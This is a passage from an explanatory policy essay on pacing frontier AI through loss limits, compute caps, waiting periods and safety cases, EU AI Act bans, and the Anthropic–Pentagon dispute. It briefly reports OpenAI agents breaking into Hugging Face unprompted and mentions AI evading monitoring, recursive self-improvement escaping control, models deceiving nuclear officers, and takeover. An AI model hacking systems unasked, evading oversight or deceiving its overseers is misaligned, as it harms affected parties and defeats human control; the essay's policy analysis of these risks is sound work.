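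Kaplan welcomed the proposal but raised three objections, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). One was that loss does not measure what a model later learns through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but Anthropic scored their overall capability at 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

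Kaplan also thinks developers could cheat while giving up almost nothing, by changing the training so that the loss looks worse but the model stays just as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model gives Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite on any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that trick, but might struggle to tell whether an unusual choice of training data was meant to make the loss look worse.

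The last objection is that developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning tasks and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that developers could also use the time to find better training methods. Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Anthropic has an interest here, since it would rather build on its chief executive's plan, but the scores for GPT-4.5 and o3 support the first objection regardless of who makes it.

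Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) observes that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. If a phrase has a total loss of 1.4, a model that reads it as two tokens averages 0.7 per token and one that reads it as four averages 0.35, although both predicted it equally well. Measuring loss per character would remove most of this difference, and Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could easily supply a shared test.

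Larsen and colleagues would still welcome the limit. They are more worried that existing pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to turn them into a fully automated AI researcher, which could then probably find a way to build smarter systems without breaking the limit.

### Moving chips away from research

The AI Futures Project's own proposal would limit the share of computing power that a company spends on making AI more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a hypothetical developer that spends 64 percent of its compute this way and 19 percent on serving customers. They would cap the 64 percent share at 15 percent from January 2027, and roughly estimate that this would delay the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. That is around three times the delay Gould and Bostock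 expect from a 60-day wait, although the two estimates do not measure quite the same thing.

The cap would cut the imaginary developer's research compute by about three quarters, but the company could sell the freed compute to customers. In an example with a slightly looser limit, customers' share of compute rises from 19 to 51 percent. If there were enough demand, a company might therefore earn more at first by complying. It would lose out later because its products would improve more slowly than they would have without the cap.

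A cap on the percentage of compute used for research also allows more research as companies buy chips. In the AI Futures Project's model, compute grows by about 180 percent a year. At that rate, a developer that cut its research share from 64 to 15 percent would have as much research compute as before after about 17 months. Larsen and Dean don't expect a year to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to set up something more durable.

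Checking compliance with the cap would take a lot of work. Each company would log every job run on its chips, classify each as capabilities research or not, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. Anything that made AI more capable would count as capabilities research, even if it also made AI safer. An outside auditor would verify the figures. Larsen and Dean suggest that companies first put the disclosures in their SB 53 frameworks and later move them to financial reports, where false statements carry more serious penalties.

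A company could still cheat by renting chips elsewhere or by labelling capabilities research as something else. In the fuller online version of the plan, Dean and Larsen admit that the basic method would not withstand the pressure of a real slowdown. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent with extra measures.

Waiting periods need similar checks. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could evade almost any such limit by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. The same doubt applies to Anthropic's 14-day promise, though the METR staff now working inside the company may help settle it.

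### Compute caps or safety cases

Amodei has more faith in limits that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. To proceed, a developer would have to present a *safety case*, an evidence-backed argument that the risk is acceptable. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has made a related argument for blocking the internal use of new models instead of reallocating compute.

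Safety cases appeal to anyone who wants restraint with few drawbacks, because a developer with a safe model loses almost no time. A compute cap slows harmless and dangerous research alike. It also does nothing by itself to make a model safer. In Larsen and Dean's example, customers receive far more of the compute it frees than safety research does.

Much then depends on how well anyone can judge a safety case. Lifland thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment. Larsen and colleagues think even pretraining loss is harder to manipulate than a promise to write a viable safety case, because loss is at least a concrete number. Neither Anthropic's laboratory trial on biological weapons nor its case on misalignment settled how large the risk was, which supports both views. A regulator with evidence like that could block nearly every new model or defer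 to the company.

For the next year or so, then, a cap looks like the more dependable way to gain time, and safety cases would become more useful as the science improved. The two sides' views are fairly close. Lifland supports giving the government power to block dangerous models despite the problems, since he trusts companies' own judgement even less. And elifland and romeo rate compute caps as only about equal to waiting periods or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because a cap slows research immediately and a wait has more effect in the long run. If one proved much easier to pass, they would push for that one.

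All of these limits also leave a company able to progress faster once they are lifted. When a compute cap ended, the company could switch its chips back to research. After a loss limit, it would have a stock of unused training methods, which rivals might steal while the limit was in force. A waiting period leaves a better model unused, though only for a few weeks or months. Larsen and colleagues think a limit does net harm only if the later rush outweighs the time gained, and that regulators could avoid the rush by lifting the limit gradually.

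### The price of acting together

If Anthropic adopted a 90-day wait and OpenAI did not, OpenAI could reach the same dangerous capabilities on its original schedule, and the world would gain little. But getting everyone to agree is hard. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported that in autumn 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took employees through three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed. It predicted that the company would soon discover how hard agreement was.

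American competition law makes it harder still, because competitors may not agree among themselves to hold back better products, and a safety motive is not an automatic defence. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, alleging that the companies' leaders had in effect made such an agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

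Amodei acknowledged in the September essay that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

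Of these proposals, voluntary common limits such as Pachocki's are the most exposed to the lawsuit. A company that chooses a 14-day wait by itself is less exposed, as is a law that imposes 60 days on every developer, because neither involves a private agreement. Kaplan describes the common limits as ones that each company could adopt "individually", and may have chosen that word for legal reasons. The legal risk gives companies another reason to want a statute, which would also bind the rivals least inclined to wait.

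An American statute would not bind China, but in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States can slow down without losing its lead because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI takes over more research, compute increasingly replaces researchers, so the country with more chips can run more experiments and use more AI across its economy. Parrack says this could go wrong if China pooled its chips while American companies could not, if export controls failed, or if the United States misjudged its lead.

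Which limits a country could adopt alone depends on the size of its lead. A 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, by Gould and Bostock's estimate, and so would use up most of the six-month American lead that Scher and colleagues estimated. A 15 percent cap on research compute, with a delay of about a year, would use up all of it unless China slowed down as well. China might slow somewhat even without a treaty, because its companies would have weaker American models to imitate or steal.

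## Bans on particular civilian and military uses

A ban on one use of AI does not reduce a country's lead, because companies can still train whatever models they like. Governments have accepted such bans fairly easily. The European Union has prohibited eight practices since February 2025 and added a ban on "nudification" apps in December 2026. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But when Anthropic asked the Pentagon to forgo two uses of Claude, the US government tried to cut the company off from every federal agency and defence contractor.

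### What the AI Act prohibits

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans the practices that lawmakers considered unacceptable. The first eight bans began to apply six months after the Act entered into force, well before most of its other rules.

| Prohibited practice | What stays legal |
|---|---|
| Manipulating people, for example subliminally, in ways likely to cause significant harm | Ordinary lawful advertising |
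| Exploiting someone's age, disability or poverty in ways likely to cause significant harm | Services designed for these groups |
| Social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated penalties | Scores for a specific lawful purpose, such as credit |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling alone | Tools that help a person assess objective evidence |
| Collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases | Targeted searches, and collecting images for other purposes |
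| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses, and reading customers' emotions |
| Using biometric data to infer race, politics, religion or sexual orientation | Labelling lawfully acquired data |
| Live facial recognition by police in public places | Searches for certain victims, missing people and serious suspects, and responses to imminent threats |

Some of these bans probably changed little. Few European companies had a social scoring product, and collecting images of faces indiscriminately was already risky under privacy law. The Dutch data protection authority fined the American company Clearview AI €30.5 million for it in 2024. The ban on inferring emotions is more likely to restrict what companies do, because some were selling software that they said could detect call-centre workers' moods from their voices. Employers can no longer use it on staff, though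 they may still use it on callers.

Police forces kept the most discretion. They need approval from a judge or an independent authority before using live facial recognition, but in an emergency they can start without it and request it within 24 hours. The ban does not cover recording a crowd and searching the footage afterwards, although other duties apply. The Act also exempts military, defence and national security uses, so it does not stop an intelligence agency from doing anything in the left-hand column.

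The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €700 million. For small companies the lower figure applies, so a firm with a turnover of €2 million could owe at most €140,000. Regulators have been able to impose these fines since August 2025, but none appears to have announced one.

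### Nudification apps

Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited selling or using AI that makes realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. This includes nudification apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. A second clause covers child sexual abuse material.

The ban covers general image generators as well as apps built for nudification. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) reports that providers may not put such systems on the European market without adequate technical safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection. Companies do not yet know exactly what will count as adequate. *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), from the Swedish site Techkoll, reports that the European Commission is consulting on draft guidelines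 until 8 January 2027.

This ban comes close to an ideal low-cost limit. The maker of a general image generator must build and maintain filters but loses hardly any legitimate customers. Only the makers of apps designed to produce fake nudes lose their business, and few people will defend them. Substitutes are also less of a problem than in the earlier voice-copying example, where a swindler could switch to text messages. A fake nude is itself the harm, and someone who wants to humiliate a classmate with one cannot get the same result from a permitted tool.

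Abusers can still evade the ban. An app's owner can operate from a country that does not enforce European fines, and anyone with some technical skill can download an open image model and remove its filters. The Act places no duties on individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes, so a teenager who makes abusive images at home is a matter for national criminal law. But many abusers have little skill or patience, and app stores and payment companies now have a good reason to drop the easiest tools. The ban will probably prevent a fair amount of abuse, though it is too new for anyone to have measured its effect.

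### Why the costlier duties slipped

The ban came from the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act (Faisal, 2026, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*). The same amendment postponed the Act's duties for *high-risk* systems, which include software that screens job applicants, grades exams or decides who gets credit. Their developers will have to manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and show that they comply before selling the product. The new deadlines are 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review. The original deadlines were August 2026 and August 2027, so companies gained sixteen months and a year respectively.

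The Commission defended the delay mainly by arguing that the technical standards were late and that companies could not easily prove compliance without them. A ban needs fewer standards, since a company can comply by not offering the product. Politics also mattered. The high-risk duties apply to many businesses with products already on sale, and European governments worried about falling behind in AI. Nudification had almost no respectable defenders, especially after users of xAI's chatbot Grok flooded the social network X with sexualised pictures of real women around the start of 2026.

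As in arms control, lawmakers banned practices that most companies could easily give up and delayed the duties that would have burdened them. How easily a rule passes is a poor guide to how many people it protects. The delayed duties cover hiring tools, which can turn away thousands of applicants who never learn why if the tools are biased.

### One sentence on nuclear weapons

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they addressed a military use of AI that the AI Act does not cover. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The commitment is a single sentence, and the readout does not define human control, name any forbidden system, or provide for inspections or penalties. Neither country ratified it.

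Each side thus promised to leave the final decision to a person, but either may still use AI to watch for launches, judge whether a warning is genuine, choose targets and recommend a response. If software with an excellent record tells a president that missiles will land in ten minutes, the president still decides but has almost no way to check the warning. American policy was already somewhat broader than the joint statement. Liang (2024) reports in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* that the administration held that a human should stay "in the loop" for both informing and executing decisions on nuclear use.

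The United States therefore gave up nothing it had planned to do. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that he did not believe anyone was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. Political leaders also have a selfish reason to comply, since few would want a machine to be able to start a nuclear war without them.

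China may have shifted its position further, at least in public. A reporter noted that China had declined to join a declaration on the same subject at a conference in Seoul a couple of months earlier. Sullivan would not explain the change and told the reporter to ask Beijing.

A promise to leave nuclear launch decisions to humans could become harder to keep. A government that fears a surprise attack on its leaders might want a system that can retaliate without them. The Soviet Union built one in the 1980s, known as Perimeter, although by most accounts it relied on officers in a bunker to launch the missiles. If AI makes a first strike more accurate or shortens the warning time, governments will be more tempted to remove people from such systems.

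If a government broke its promise to keep a human in control of nuclear launches, outsiders probably wouldn't notice. Unlike a nuclear test, the breach might produce no outward sign until a launch. Nuclear command systems are among a state's most closely guarded secrets, and neither country would let the other examine the software. Even if inspectors got in, they might find an officer and a button, and would then have to judge whether the officer had enough time and information to refuse to launch.

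Sullivan defended the statement by saying "You need to start somewhere". He saw a long-term danger in two nuclear powers being unable to agree on anything in this area. He also admitted he had no assurance that Donald Trump, who would take office two months later, would carry it forward. The statement's direct safety value is therefore close to zero for now. It would mainly be useful as a first step towards talks on AI in early warning and targeting, where the two militaries might have to change their plans.

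### Anthropic's two exclusions

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon concerned limits that Anthropic, as the supplier, had set on the use of its AI model, Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the history, which is mostly undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for them to allow uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and *lethal autonomous warfare*, in which AI would use deadly force without a human making the decision.

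The Pentagon worked under these terms without apparent trouble. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked for a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions.

Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. For example, an agency might lawfully hold location records on millions of people and never have had enough analysts to follow them all, but AI would let it do so. Both arguments were about uses the law permits. Pentagon policy allows autonomous weapons after a senior review, so a promise to stay within the law would not have ruled them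 out.

The Pentagon held that elected leaders and their officials decide how the country fights, within the law. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February 2026 that its concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. Under Secretary Emil Michael objected to Anthropic's suggestion that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

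A commander cannot wait mid-operation for a software company to decide whether the operation fits its terms. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, calls this "operational uncertainty" and thinks the government is entitled to avoid it with any supplier on which a mission depends. The danger was smaller than it sounds, however, because the two exclusions existed only as written terms. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and it could not switch off or alter a model after delivery.

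Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare it a *supply chain risk*, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert government systems. He might instead use emergency powers to make it supply Claude without restrictions, on the grounds that Claude was essential to national security. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

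### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to challenge its designations in separate courts because the government had made them under two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no proper chance to respond. The law in that case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system, and Lin saw no evidence that Anthropic would. The day after the Pentagon signed off on the designation, it was still negotiating with Anthropic, and Michael wrote that the two sides were "very close". Lin stressed that the Pentagon could buy AI from another supplier.

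The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on 25 September under a 2018 law that defines risk more broadly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The two judges in the majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions. But Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever.

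That reasoning would apply to almost any AI company. During the hearing, one of the two judges, Neomi Rao, called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In the California case, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had never meant the law to cover a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same threat.

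On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and the request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and those that contractors run for it.

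### A narrow limit at a high price

The limit barely restricted what the Pentagon did. The Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The American military also said that humans made the final decisions when it used AI in the 2026 conflict with Iran, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

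Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, many times the value of the July 2025 agreement. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. Lin's order has prevented much of this loss so far.

Even a narrow limit can therefore take away something a government wants to keep. Accepting the exclusions would not have changed the Pentagon's current plans, but it would have reduced some of its freedom to change them and some of its authority over its own operations. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company". A government may refuse to let a supplier impose a limit even when it is willing to restrain itself. The Pentagon abandoned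 blinding lasers in 1995 after its own officials decided that it could do without them.

How far this applies to other companies depends on why the government reacted so harshly, and the two courts disagree about that. If Lin is right, Anthropic's main offence was to argue in public, and a quieter company might have kept the same two exclusions with little harm to its business. The two years of calm support this reading. The appeals court found instead that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential. Hegseth's January order that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause supports that finding. Most likely, Anthropic would have lost the Pentagon's business for the refusal alone, and the public quarrel explains why the government also targeted the rest of its business.

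The exclusions also did little to improve safety. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Amodei called that agreement's safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to staff, but even if they were excellent, the Pentagon had shown that it could replace a supplier whose terms it disliked. If the Pentagon had instead kept Claude and broken the terms, Anthropic would probably never have known.

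Congress could do better by writing the same two limits into law. The law would cover every supplier, and the Pentagon could no longer complain that a private company was overruling elected officials. The Pentagon might well oppose such a law because it would still lose the freedom to change its plans, but its opposition would at least show how much it valued the two uses.

### Harms that a ban on uses cannot prevent

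Bans on particular uses of AI work best when the harm comes from how someone chooses to use it, when victims notice the harm, and when regulators can find the seller or user. Nudification apps meet these conditions fairly well, and so does emotion monitoring at work, because employees can complain. Secret surveillance does not, because its targets may never find out.

The bans do much less about a model that is dangerous no matter which uses are permitted. Making a biological weapon is already a serious crime almost everywhere, and another law against using AI to do it will not deter a terrorist who is prepared to commit mass murder. The risk depends on whether the developer's safeguards stop the model from helping the terrorist.

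Failures also matter more for engineered pathogens than for fake nudes. If a ban and its safeguards stopped 95 of every 100 attempts, they would spare most victims of fake nudes, but any one of the five remaining attempts to use a pathogen could start an epidemic.

Other dangers arise without a user choosing a forbidden use. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, nobody had asked them to attack it, and hacking was already illegal. A ban on uses restricts what people do with a model, so it does not help if the model acts unprompted. Most such bans also take effect too late, like the British plan to regulate AI at the point of use. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act applies only when someone sells an AI system or puts it to use. EU lawmakers evidently saw this gap, because the Act has separate duties for general-purpose models that pass its compute threshold.

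The nudification ban makes companies build safeguards into their products. A legislature could extend this approach by prohibiting the sale of any model that lacks strong protection against helping with biological weapons. This would prevent more harm, but it would no longer leave model development unrestricted. Knowledge that helps a weapon-maker also helps vaccine researchers, so the safeguards would block some valuable work. Developers who publish their weights might have to stop, since they could not keep the safeguards in place. The rule would resemble Anthropic's ASL-3, and it would be just as difficult to test when a model is dangerous enough to need the safeguards.

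A few bans on uses do address the more general danger. Amodei's proposed waiting period is one, since recursive self-improvement may be how AI gets out of control. Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions is another, because a malfunctioning or hostile model could not fire the weapons by itself, though it might still deceive the officers who can.

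## Do mild limits lead to stricter ones or replace them?

Jake Sullivan defended the nuclear statement by saying that you need to start somewhere, and people defend most weak limits the same way. Few supporters of SB 53 or of a 14-day waiting period think either is enough. They hope a first limit will give officials experience and get companies used to reporting to them, so that a second limit is easier to pass. Sceptics expect a first limit to make a second one harder to pass. Once a government has acted, the public may relax, as it did about nuclear testing after 1963, and opponents of strict rules can argue that the mild one already deals with the problem.

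### How the ozone treaty tightened

The best example of mild limits leading to stricter ones is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Manufacturers once used these chemicals in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. At first, the protocol only required developed countries to begin phasing out CFCs in 1993 and halve their consumption from 1986 levels by 1998, according to *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol*, a history from the US Environmental Protection Agency. These cuts would not have solved the problem, because CFCs last for decades and would have kept accumulating.

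The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, originally required developed countries to halve their CFC use by 1998. In June 1990, governments meeting in London agreed to end CFC use in those countries by 2000. In Copenhagen in November 1992, they moved the deadline for ending nearly all use to the start of 1996 and added a 75 percent cut by 1994.

The treaty made its limits unusually easy to tighten. It required governments to reassess them in 1990 and at least every four years after that, with advice from expert panels. UNEP's *Adjustments agreed in 1990 in London* (1990) cites these assessments as the basis for the new cuts. After an assessment, governments can change the limits on a chemical already on the list through an *adjustment*. The secretariat circulates the proposal at least six months before a meeting, and the parties try to reach consensus. As a last resort, a two-thirds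 majority can decide, according to the text published by Japan's trade ministry, METI. An adjustment binds every party without further ratification, including any that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an *amendment*, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

Governments that joined the treaty had therefore agreed to cuts they had not yet seen. Even the original 50 percent cut, which followed a smaller first cut, applied by default. Under the text published by Britain's foreign ministry, FCDO (1990), a government that wanted to stop at the first cut needed the support of two-thirds of the parties voting, representing two-thirds of consumption.

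The 1963 test ban treaty, by contrast, was hard to tighten, because any amendment needed the consent of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. In 1991 other countries tried to amend it into a full ban, but American opposition was enough to stop them.

The ozone treaty tightened for reasons besides its procedure. Scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and by 1988 they had strong evidence that CFCs caused it. DuPont, the largest producer, announced that year that it would stop making them. UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) quotes the Finnish environment minister as saying that governments reached a political agreement to strengthen the treaty soon after it took effect in early 1989. The procedure let governments act on that agreement quickly, but did not create it.

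### Did cheap substitutes do the work?

Dugoua (2025), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, disputes the common explanation that the Montreal Protocol succeeded because industry already had good substitutes for CFCs. If that explanation is right, Montreal is another case of states giving up what they can easily replace, and has little to teach about AI. Her 2021 working paper of the same title compares CFC substitutes with molecules that had similar uses but no connection to ozone, and finds that patents on the substitutes rose substantially by comparison after governments signed the treaty. LSE's summary of the research, also of the same title, attributes almost all the science and innovation on substitutes to the period after Montreal. On this account, the first modest cut led companies to develop alternatives, which made the next cut cheaper.

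Patents are a better measure of research effort than of price, and the treaty's effect is hard to separate from companies' reaction to the alarming science. But the explanation makes commercial sense. A chemical company had little reason to perfect a more expensive coolant until it could expect customers to need one. Once it had the coolant, it stood to gain from a complete ban on the old one.

The same process could work for some limits on AI. If a law required every developer to have classifiers against biological weapons, more firms would compete to build good ones, and a stricter standard would become cheaper to meet. Chip monitoring could improve in the same way. The process is much less likely to work for limits on capability itself, because a company that wants a system able to outthink everyone has no harmless substitute to sell. Refrigerator makers could change the coolant and still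 sell a product that keeps food cold.

The Montreal procedure would also be slow for AI. Proposals for an adjustment need six months' notice, and the adjustment takes about another six months to enter into force. If training methods improve sixfold a year, a compute threshold would loosen by a factor of six before the adjustment took effect.

### Experiments with a carbon tax

The sceptics' best evidence comes from climate policy. The behavioural scientists David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published six experiments in 2019 on whether a mild policy lowers support for a strict one. The strict policy was usually a carbon tax of $40 a ton. The mild one was a *nudge*, which steers people without removing any choice. Under it, electricity companies would enrol customers in a renewable energy plan by default, and anyone could opt out.

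In the first experiment, 201 Americans recruited online imagined they were policymakers. Half could either introduce the tax or do nothing. The other half could introduce the tax, the nudge, both or neither. Support for the tax was 15 percentage points lower in the second group, even though they could choose both.

Later experiments varied the description of the tax, the kind of nudge and the order of the questions. The table gives the percentage who supported the carbon tax, with or without the nudge.

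| Comparison | People compared | Tax alone or asked about first | Nudge also available or asked about first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat of the first experiment | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| Same, with the tax described as more painful | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| Painful tax and green energy nudge | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| Painful tax and retirement savings nudge | 400 | 44% | 44% |
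| Order of questions varied, general public | 409 | 61% | 43% |
| Order varied, graduates of a public policy school | 321 | 76% | 59% |
| Order varied, final experiment | 379 | 70% | 60% |

The retirement nudge served as a control. It did not lower support for the tax, which it should have done if people simply disliked adopting two policies at once. The effect also appeared when the researchers paired a retirement nudge with higher social security taxes. Among the public, support for those taxes fell from 59 to 41 percent when people considered the nudge first. Considering a tax first did not reduce support for a nudge.

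The drop was not statistically significant in either version of the repeat or in the final experiment. Across all the climate experiments, the average effect was 0.30 standard deviations, which is fairly small by the conventions of psychology but could easily change the result of a close vote.

The final experiment also tested two ways of removing the effect. When people learned that the nudge would cut emissions only slightly, 72 percent supported the tax, compared with 60 percent of those who considered the nudge first without this information. Among people who learned that the government could use the revenue to lower other taxes, 73 percent supported the tax. Telling people about the nudge's small effect did not significantly reduce support for the nudge. The researchers concluded that a mild policy gives people false hope of solving a problem without paying much, and that accurate information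 removes this hope.

### Voluntary promises and contrary results

Climate nudges are only loosely comparable to AI safety frameworks, because companies adopt those frameworks themselves. Voluntary environmental efforts by industry are a closer comparison. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) asked voters, environmental activists and government officials about strict environmental laws, then described such efforts and asked again. Even fairly modest efforts reduced support for strict laws in all three groups.

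In one example from Malhotra (2019), the strict law was a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. Companies could instead promise to use 30 or 70 percent recycled content in their containers, with either half or all of the industry taking part. In simulations based on the results, supporters of regulation prevailed in 68 percent of cases if companies did nothing, 16 percent if the whole industry made the weaker promise, and 4 percent if it made the stronger one. A strong promise from only part of the industry made little difference.

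If the same holds for AI, one careful company is unlikely to weaken demand for a law. The greater risk is a weak promise that every large developer signs, because it looks like a complete substitute for a law. But safety advocates also want every developer to sign, since a promise by one company doesn't bind its rivals.

Other researchers have found the opposite effect, or none. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found that public support for legislation could rise when companies announced changes such as switching to cage-free eggs. The effect depended on people's politics. One explanation is that an announcement alerts people to a problem they had not thought needed a law.

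Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021), in *Moderating spillover*, asked Americans about everyday habits such as using low-energy light bulbs, and then about a carbon tax. Recalling these habits reduced support for the tax only when the researchers presented it as a cost to individuals and did not ask people to connect their habits with their values. When people made that connection, support rose. These results are mildly encouraging for AI, because limits on frontier training would fall first on a few companies. But Malhotra and his colleagues found displacement even though the strict rules in their experiments applied to companies.

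*Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions* (Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct challenge. The researchers ran experiments with 303 people in Iran, 308 students in Australia and about 625 members of the Australian public. Some participants rated mostly or only lifestyle changes, and others rated mostly or only government policies. Support for government action stayed high in every group. The researchers were responding to *Costly Distractions*, in which Hagmann, Liao and colleagues had argued that individual and systemic solutions compete for people's limited attention. The results count against that broader theory more than against the carbon tax experiments, because Ghasemi and colleagues did not offer participants a mild policy as an alternative to a strict one.

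*How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* (Raimi, 2021) reviews the earlier research and concludes that displacement is real but often small, and that advocates can avoid it. The later evidence seems to fit that conclusion too. However, all these experiments measure what people say within minutes of reading about a policy. None tracks public opinion for years after a mild law passes, though long-term opinion matters most for the choice between a weak AI law now and a strong one later.

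### What has happened with AI

No published survey or experiment appears to have tested whether offering a mild AI rule reduces support for a strict one. A researcher could test this cheaply by asking half the respondents in a survey whether they support a licensing law for frontier models, and asking the other half about the same law alongside a transparency law like SB 53.

The closest large study is Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of imaginary AI policies with randomly varied features. People chose policies that put safety first about 12 percentage points more often than policies that put innovation first. Their preference for government rules over self-regulation by technology companies was only about a quarter as large. For AI in the workplace they had no clear preference between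 the two, and Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation. People rated even the less popular features above the midpoint of the scale.

People who want safety but care much less about who provides it might accept an industry promise, especially if every company signs it. But Lundgren and Tallberg did not test this, and someone who rates self-regulation favourably may also want a law.

The history of company frameworks supports, up to a point, the hopeful view that mild limits lead to stricter ones. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies promised to publish their own. California made this a legal duty in 2025, partly because the largest developers were already doing it. New York copied most of California's law. Illinois added independent audits, which made its law stricter than California's, less than three years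 after Anthropic published its framework.

But the states did not make any particular promise compulsory, and none has replaced the commitment that Anthropic dropped with a legal duty to pause.

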